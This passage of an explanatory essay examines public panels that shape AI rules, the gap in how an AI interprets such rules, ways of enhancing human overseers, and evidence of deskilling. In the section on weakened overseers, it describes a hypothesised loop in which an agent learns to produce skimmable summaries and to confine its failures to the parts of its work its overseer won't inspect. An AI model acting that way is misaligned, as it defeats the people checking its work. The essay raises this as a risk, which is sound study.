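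For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. Experts didn't brief the participants, who also didn't talk to each other, so the exercise was closer to a large structured survey than to a full citizen panel.

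The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals the training method couldn't carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. An algorithm sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The formula is stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a form of it. A statement would fail if everyone in the larger group agreed with it but only 70% of the smaller group did. This protects the smaller group, but it also means the constitution tends to omit whatever the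 two groups disagree about, and those may be the questions on which a developer most needs public guidance.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they measured.

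The exercise had a modest effect at Anthropic. The company added a principle on accessibility, drawn from the exercise, when it trained its Claude 3 models in 2024. But the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

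### Forums that companies commission

Meta has run Community Forums since 2022, mostly using Stanford's deliberative polling method. The 2023 forum was about how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, and another 1,108 people served as controls.

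Selection by lot only partly determined who took part. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer panels, about a third of whom were interested. It invited 3,974 of them, and 39% turned up. Weighting can correct for the age or education of the people who stayed away, but not fully for their being busier or more suspicious of Meta.

Participants in the forum became somewhat more favorable toward AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% among Americans and from 65.8% to 74.6% among Spaniards. An AI company was a partner in the event, which might raise suspicion that the briefing materials favored AI. However, an outside advisory committee vetted them, and the share of participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by over 11 points in both countries.

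Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum guided its notices telling users about AI activity, its approach to what chatbots remember, and its decision to make AI agents more neutral by default. It also says an earlier forum, on harassment in virtual reality, played a direct role in a speech-detection feature called mute assist. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these changes it would have made without the forums.

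By 2025 the subject had moved from chatbots to agents. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies joined a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of high-risk medical and financial ones. They became more open to the high-risk tasks if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but does not name any product that changed because of them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announces another forum for 2026 with more companies.

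### Panels that advise governments

Public bodies and universities have held smaller panels. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people spent the last four months of 2024 considering AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In October 2025, Stanford polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado on Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out 20 proposals that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced in November 2025.

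So far citizen panels have mainly produced advice, and it is hard to find a rule that a government changed because of one. Snohomish County may be the best candidate for such a change, because the county took up the question itself and the recommendations concern its own conduct.

California sought broad participation by letting any resident contribute views on AI through its Engaged California programme. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the results will "help guide" policy. Because anyone could join, the participants may differ considerably from Californians in general.

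### The Habermas Machine

Critics can easily dismiss a small citizen panel as forty people's opinion, but a large panel is hard to run because so many people can't hold one conversation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI could combine the results of many small discussions, which would let tens of thousands of people take part in an assembly.

The main evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, perhaps 32, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning draft, or the top few to choose from. Members write criticisms, and the system repeats the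 process with revised drafts.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after using the AI mediator, but not after unmediated discussion. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with a group chosen to reflect the UK's demographics, though this was not an independent replication.

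A 56% preference is a small lead over people acting as mediators. The machine's bigger advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and a person takes minutes. The groups also had at most five members, who did not speak to each other directly.

At that scale, the machine's statements included minority views fairly well, about as well as human-written ones did. The first drafts weighted minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised drafts gave them somewhat more weight than that.

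But the result depends on the designers' choices. Suppose four members of a five-person group would give statement A a 9 out of 10 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give statement B a 6. Adding up the scores selects A, 37 to 30, but a rule that protects the least satisfied member selects B. An earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule. Members can vote only on machine-written drafts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the design ensured a representative range of drafts. The predicted votes may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

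Statements from larger groups are harder to check. Tessler and colleagues note that with 1,000 opinions, it is already difficult to tell whether a statement reflects them or includes some the model made up. They suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally across the whole group. People could inspect the statement at every level. But if 100 of the 1,000 hold an unusual view, and each table's statement mentions only views that at least three members share, then with random seating the view would appear in only about seven of the 100 tables' statements. It would probably disappear at the next level.

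Other critics reject consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a system named after him that searches for the most agreeable statement may work against his ideas. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites research in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join deliberations facilitated by AI. If sceptics decline, a panel on AI loses the members it most needs.

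The machine also saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read and write, as *Habermolt* (2026) observes. One solution is to have an AI agent deliberate on each person's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested this with 746 people. Most would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using a single model and taking part directly. However, agents had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, so people who knew how to instruct an agent could have more influence than others. Prabhu recommends using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

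### Who decides what the rule means?

Even if a panel does its work well and agrees on a general rule, that rule must still be applied to millions of particular cases after the panel has disbanded. This is the interpretation gap. If an AI applies the rule, the AI also decides what the rule means.

The view that emerged from the 2025 forum on agents could be written as a rule that an agent must get the user's approval before any high-risk financial action. One AI might interpret "high-risk" as a sum over $500, while another might interpret it as an action that is hard to undo.

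| What the agent is about to do | Risk means a large sum | Risk means hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Move $5,000 between the user's own accounts | Asks | Goes ahead |
| Cancel a $30-a-month health insurance policy | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Send $2,000 to a stranger | Asks | Asks |
| Pay a $12 deposit that the shop will refund | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Both readings fit the panel's words. If agents took ten million financial actions a day and the readings differed on 2% of them, the choice of reading would decide 200,000 cases daily. The panel couldn't decide that many itself. If ten members needed an hour to settle one case, the panel's full 6,400 member-hours would cover 640 cases. A developer that wants its agent to seem smooth also has a reason to prefer whichever reading interrupts users less.

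In Collective Constitutional AI, one public principle asked for responses "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". The model trained on the public's principles explained that the moon landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. The public's model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. Huang and colleagues find these two behaviours consistent, and most participants might well agree. But nobody voted on how to separate factual questions from political ones, and a question such as whether a carbon tax would work could be treated as either.

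Conflicts between principles widen the gap. For example, a clear, concise answer may have to leave out the other side of an argument. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that these decisions need much more human input. They also could not directly measure whether a model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a specific principle.

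People can fill the gap too. Meta describes the 2023 forum's input as direction about values that the company can return to over time and apply to many product decisions. Meta's staff then decide what the public meant, so the people making that judgment work for the company that the panel was supposed to guide.

### Bringing cases back

One remedy is to have panels judge cases as well as write rules. Huang and colleagues suggest asking participants whether a model behaved appropriately in particular situations. If a panel ruled on 200 randomly chosen disputed payments and the AI had reached the same answer in 180, the AI's estimated rate of agreement with the panel across all disputed payments would be about 90%, give or take four points. At ten hours a case, this would use 2,000 of the panel's 6,400 hours, even if the agents took a billion actions a day. The sample has to include cases the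 AI treated as easy, because it may be misreading the rule with high confidence.

A panel could also publish its rulings with reasons, as courts do. If it ruled that cancelling insurance is high-risk whatever the price, that precedent would settle thousands of similar cases. The AI would still have to decide which cases are similar. For example, cancelling a gym membership with a long waiting list resembles both the insurance case and the refundable deposit case. Precedents leave the AI less room for interpretation and make it easier for outsiders to notice when it has stretched a rule.

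The public would also need a way to withdraw a rule that isn't working as intended. A rule could lapse after a year unless a new panel renewed it, or a regulator could suspend it if the AI's decisions differed too often from the panel's. In line with this approach, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A later panel would have different members, though, who might disagree with the first panel about the rule's purpose.

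### Agendas, mandates and time

Advocates think public involvement is worth having even if it is imperfect. The technologist Aviv Ovadya argues that the people AI affects should decide together how to curb it (*Ovadya: Controlling AI via allotted bodies*, 2023). The Collective Intelligence Project, where Divya Siddarth worked on Collective Constitutional AI, stresses the need to act quickly because companies are already settling questions by default as they release agents (*Frontier AI Agents with collective input*).

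Landemore proposes first consulting hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use, which could yield a draft global constitution within months. People would then improve the draft through live online deliberation, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. Landemore accepts that the chatbots aren't neutral, citing an Economist investigation that found leading models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. The early draft would also have limited legitimacy, but Landemore notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them.

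Whoever sets a panel's agenda can limit what it can say. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, and all twelve questions were about how chatbots should behave, not whether or how quickly the company should release them. A panel that could add its own questions would be a stronger check, but it would have less time for each one.

Weak mandates are probably the more serious problem. Landemore, who advised an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to find ways of gathering public input, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Nearly all the panels described here lacked the authority to change or stop anything, so they weren't overseers. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a stronger mandate, in which a randomly selected council would choose a small set of model constitutions and a developer would have to adopt one of them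 to win federal contracts. The interpretation gap would remain, and the council would have much less control if others drafted the options.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and states. AI companies and governments might all prefer a slower race if each could trust the others to slow down too, but evaluators brought in by the companies can't give a rival government that assurance. The assembly's members would still need technical experts to tell them what was happening inside the companies. Their independence would make the assembly's findings more credible but wouldn't increase anyone's capacity to inspect the companies.

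Panels are also slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and the public helped to remake the American system for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. In Ireland, which has more experience with citizens' assemblies than most countries, a parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in its second, in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

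A standing panel with rotating members could respond faster than one that organisers have to assemble from scratch. It would also partly answer the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which argues that research should focus less on temporary groups chosen by lot and more on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unions, patient groups and local newspapers represent the population less closely than a random sample, but they still exist when an AI starts applying the rule.

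## Can people be made better overseers?

A better overseer reviews each piece of work faster, or catches more of the AI's mistakes in the same time. Training already helps people do this to some extent. Drugs have small effects, brain implants don't help healthy people think faster, and a child born from an embryo selected today would not be an adult until the late 2040s. People may also get worse at judging work unaided once they are used to AI, although the best-known medical evidence for this is disputed.

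### Drugs

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy and methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Healthy people take both hoping to concentrate better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared these drugs or d-amphetamine with a placebo in healthy adults who weren't sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved test performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no clear effect. These gains would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th on modafinil or the 58th on methylphenidate. Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention the most, each by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Better sustained attention could matter to reviewers, who catch fewer dangerous commands as a session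 goes on.

Other reviews are no more favorable. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* finds "only limited potential" for the drug in people who aren't sleep-deprived. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* covers 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate with 1,409 participants. It concludes that the benefit is probably modest, partly because studies that found no effect seem less likely to be published, and suggests that healthy users may take the drugs more for energy and motivation than for sharper thinking. *Pills or Push-Ups* cites an earlier estimate for methylphenidate of 1.4 standard deviations, far larger than later estimates, but still concludes that drugs work no better than exercise, sleep or computer training.

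Drugs seem to do little for the abilities an overseer most needs. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment* found that stimulants made people slightly more accurate on tests of processing speed but no better at planning or making decisions, though few studies had looked at either. In a trial of 40 healthy adults reported in MDedge's *Cognition-boosting ‘smart drugs’ not so smart for healthy people* (2022), people on the drugs spent longer on a complex problem and made more moves, but did no better overall. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found no effect on thinking, perhaps because the tests were too easy for well-educated volunteers, but the drug made them feel better. Overseers who wrongly feel sharper may check less.

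Cognitive-enhancement drugs could be introduced quickly and widely, since they already exist and millions of people could take them. But if a drug let every reviewer work 10% faster, which is probably generous, and AI throughput grew 4.6-fold a year, that growth would cancel the gain in 23 days. An employer would have to weigh this gain against the side effects and the pressure on staff to take a drug they don't want in order to keep their jobs.

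### Ten bits a second

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that how slowly people can get information out of their heads limits their work with AI.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) predict that a person with an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, for which a telephone is good enough. A bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a fast typist, at 120 words a minute or about ten characters a second, produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar rates for people playing video games, memorising packs of cards and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, even though the senses take in something like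 a billion bits a second.

Results so far fit that prediction. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, had reached 8 bits a second on a cursor task. The company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Willett and colleagues at Stanford (2023) decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong, compared with about 160 words a minute in ordinary conversation. These are large improvements for someone who can't move or speak, but an engineer with working hands would gain nothing.

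Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, is developing a faster brain implant. It reported in 2025 that the implant had carried more than 200 bits a second in sheep, and it then won American approval for a first long-term trial in people who have lost their speech. The sheep test measured how well the implant's signals identified the sounds the animals were hearing, so it shows that the implant can carry more than 10 bits a second but doesn't show that anyone can make decisions at that rate.

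If an engineer spends ten minutes on a review, including two and a half minutes typing 100 words of comments, an implant that made the typing instantaneous would cut the review to seven and a half minutes. The time saved would offset about ten weeks of growth in AI throughput at 4.6-fold a year, and dictation software would deliver most of the saving without surgery. Sending the decision itself faster would save almost no time, because approving or rejecting takes only a single bit.

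The 10-bit estimate measures how fast people express choices, which is little evidence of how good those choices are. The argument based on it therefore wouldn't apply to an implant that improved memory or attention. Hampson and colleagues (2018) raised memory scores by roughly a third in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Those patients had damaged memories, and brain surgery is much harder to justify in healthy people. Use is also very limited. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had received its implant.

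### An implant that runs an AI

An implant could also deliver an AI's advice directly to the overseer's brain. Whether that extends the person's judgment or replaces it is partly a philosophical question. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's mind if he always has it with him, can consult it easily and believes what is written in it without checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last condition suits AI badly, because people ought to check its output. The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's (2019) idea of an "AI extender", which adds to a person's abilities without requiring automatic belief. An extender could weaken the person's own abilities, make them dependent on it, or let someone manipulate them through it.

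The better an overseer's implant meets the philosophers' conditions for being part of the mind, the less able the overseer is to catch the implant's errors.

Suppose an engineer reviewing a code change could use either of two brain implants. The first brings up the report of a similar failure two years ago and runs any test the engineer thinks of. The engineer can read the report and doubt its relevance. The second produces a feeling that the change is unsafe. The engineer may be unable to distinguish this feeling from a judgment based on their own experience, and so has nothing to inspect. The first implant seems to extend the engineer's judgment, while the second seems to replace it, even if the second is right more often.

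Real devices would fall somewhere in between, so it would be better to measure their effects. An organisation could test an implant like any other AI adviser, by changing its advice on closed cases. Comparing correction rates with the implant on and off would show whether it was helping oversight or only accuracy.

Even if the implant counts as part of the person, so that its verdict is the person's own, one AI would still be checking another. If the implant ran the same model as the coding agent, the two would tend to miss the same faults. The manufacturer could also change the overseer's judgment overnight with a software update. Treating the implant's verdict as the person's may still be reasonable when deciding who deserves the blame.

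### Choosing embryos

Fertility treatment often produces several embryos, and parents can have their DNA tested before choosing one. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos, instead of one at random, is expected to raise IQ by about

E(n) × r × 15/√2 points.

Here r is the correlation between score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do. E(n) is the expected distance of the best of n random draws above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred, so extra embryos soon add little.

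In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what selection might achieve with much better genetic knowledge. Their figures correspond to a genetic score that explains half the variation in IQ, while the best scores in 2019 explained about 5%.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains half the variation | Gain if it explains 5% |
|---|---|---|
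| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that embryo screening with the technology of the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, with wide variation. In real families with many children, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

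Companies now promise more. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and telling clients to expect a gain of more than six IQ points. Gaining six points by choosing among ten embryos would require a genetic score that explained about 14% of the variation between people. That may be achievable, since scores have improved since 2019. But scores partly reflect family circumstances, which embryos of the same parents share, so they predict differences between those embryos less well than differences between strangers. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that such testing wasn't ready for clinical use, and nobody can check the IQ predictions until the children are old enough to test.

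Parents who conceived in early 2027 would have a twenty-year-old in late 2047. Even if AI throughput grew only 30% a year, it would grow 190-fold by then. Margondai and colleagues find that, on well-defined tasks, AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better within one or two years. Ten or more such periods could pass before that child was old enough to review AI work. Few children would benefit, too, since about 2.6% of American births in 2023 followed IVF and most of those parents weren't selecting for intelligence.

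### Training and education

In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. That is about the gain Karavani and colleagues expected from an embryo test, and a government can offer schooling to everyone. Researchers still dispute whether the gain extends to general reasoning or mostly to the skills that IQ tests measure.

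Training aimed at a particular kind of judgment can work in very little time. Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, and found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made volunteers 6 to 11% more accurate over the following year. Feedback may help more. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed nearly twice the share of a coding agent's silent defects once they had seen how they did on earlier tasks. If that held up in real work, it would offset almost five months of growth in AI throughput. The study was small, but no drug or implant has produced a gain close to that size.

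Mitchell and colleagues also suggest teaching overseers what kinds of errors to expect, how fluent output differs from correct output, and how to notice when their attention is flagging. This seems sensible, but nobody seems to have measured how much such training improves the review of AI agents.

The former British government adviser Geoff Mulgan proposes a much broader effort in *The Case for Cognitive Rearmament* (2026). He argues that countries should teach people from primary school onwards to spot lies and weigh several points of view, as Finland does, and make adult education a primary duty of public broadcasters. He cites falling IQ scores in several rich countries since about 2000 and school results that peaked in 2012. He also cites the share of adults who can't use mathematical reasoning to evaluate whether a statement is valid, which bears directly on oversight: a quarter in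 high-income countries and 35% in the United States.

Both declines began well before chatbots, so AI can't have started them. Mulgan is mainly worried about propaganda and doesn't estimate how much such an education would improve people's judgment. This education would reach more people than any other form of enhancement, but today's primary school pupils won't be reviewing AI work for a decade or more.

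### The case for enhancing people first

On these numbers, enhancement looks like a poor way to get more reviews done. Its most serious advocates want it for another purpose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They call for an international halt to its development, and see making people smarter as one of the best uses of the time a halt would provide. Supporters of germline enhancement, which changes or selects the genes a child inherits, make a similar case. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveys the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024).

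Advocates of cognitive enhancement argue that some problems can't be solved by adding more hours of work, and that a thousand ordinary mathematicians don't add up to one great one. If a dangerous AI has to be safe the first time anyone runs it, researchers need to recognise an unsound plan before they try it, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone alive can do this reliably. A few hundred people with that ability might find a way to build trustworthy AI or to verify what an AI does. One sound method would be more valuable than any number of reviews because it can cover an unlimited number of decisions. Enhancement would then help oversight scale, even though enhanced people can't be copied.

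A modest rise in a group's average IQ also greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. About 135 people in 100,000 have an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 2.5 points and the spread stayed the same, the number would be about 230. With a rise of 11.5 points, it would be nearly 1,300.

The obvious objection is that the plan needs a halt of two decades or more, and a world that could enforce one could also spend that time on ordinary research, with far more people working on the problem than now. Advocates answer that more time doesn't help researchers who can't tell good ideas from bad ones. The two sides disagree about how hard the problem is. If it is only moderately hard, ordinary research during a long halt would make enhancement unnecessary, and without a halt, enhancement would come too late.

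Safety is harder to assess because the subjects are children who can't consent, and mistakes may take decades to appear. Genes that favour one trait often affect others. Some variants linked to more education, for example, are also linked to a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Editing embryos, unlike selecting them, would also risk unintended changes to their DNA.

Unequal access to cognitive enhancement matters for oversight as well as for fairness. If only rich families or rich countries could afford it, the people best able to judge AI would come from a narrow group with its own interests, and everyone else would have trouble checking them. The public would in some ways have the same problem it has with AI, because it would be relying on reasoning it can't follow, though these overseers would at least have human motives and a court could question them.

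Cognitive enhancement doesn't give overseers more hours, and an engineer who thinks twice as fast still faces AI output that grows several-fold a year. The case for putting enhancement first therefore holds only if the enhanced people work on oversight methods and leave the reviewing to others.

### Does working with AI weaken overseers?

Even before any enhancement is available, people may be losing the skills they already have. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of industrial plants and aircraft get too little practice to take over when automation fails. She observed that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have those skills.

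Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, developers train the next model on those approvals, and the model learns to produce more such summaries. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might even confine its failures to those parts of its work. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show it happening.

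The best evidence on programmers is about skills they fail to learn when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill most like review. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

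How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal.

| What participants asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, later write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Write the code, then help them understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
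| Write code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have learned more anyway. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation* questions the popular reading that the study proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The study measured what people remembered about one library within the hour, and nobody lost a skill they already had. The result isn't confined to beginners, however. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

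Even a few minutes of AI help can make people do worse when they next work alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved fraction problems with an AI that would give them the answers, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

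That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and AI help let some weak participants through. In the second experiment they based exclusions on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. Most of the harm was among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have been annoyed at losing the AI, so this is better evidence about effort on a dull task than about a professional's skills.

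### The endoscopists

The most direct evidence of experts getting worse after using AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI on some days to highlight possible growths. It compared 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived with 648 done afterwards on days when it was off. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

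The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it has several other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Margondai and colleagues add that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination didn't fall.

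The Hospitalist reports that the decline was larger in clinics that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a clinic with an unusually good three months tends to be closer to average in the next three.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

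| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. They also got no benefit from the AI while they had it, and if they hardly relied on it, they had little reason to do worse without it. The inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss.

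The two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm, if real, may wear off. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result a reassuring signal.

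Patients might accept some loss in their doctors' unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, more than the 6 points the Polish doctors lost when working without it. Overseers are in a different position because they need their unaided judgment exactly when the AI is wrong.

### How worried should we be?

People also worried that earlier technologies would weaken their minds. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, and another covering more than 400,000 older adults in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people use more technology. AI could differ from a calculator because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but Margondai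 and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with little good evidence so far.

Aviation is probably the closest parallel. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots used to automation could still handle the aircraft well, but had lost more of their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which is close to what an overseer has to do.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. They also cite a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but it adds little to their case because it had 54 participants and its analysis has drawn published criticism. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that nobody can currently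 tell whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because companies' records show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it. Fan proposes linking these records, with people's consent, to separate tests of their unaided ability.

### Practising without AI

The usual remedy is regular work without AI. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox compares this to pilots flying without autopilot, and says employers should require it rather than rely on good intentions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and without it, and treating missed planted faults as a sign that someone needs a break or retraining.

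Practice takes time away from review. If the ten engineers spent a tenth of their 2,400 daily minutes on it, they would review 216 changes instead of 240. They would still catch more faults if practice kept their correction rate at 50% and it would otherwise have dropped below 45%. An organisation could test this by measuring the correction rate with and without practice. The test would be worth doing because none of the studies above examined whether regular unaided practice preserves the ability to oversee AI. If the Norwegian result is a guide, skills may come back after a period without AI.

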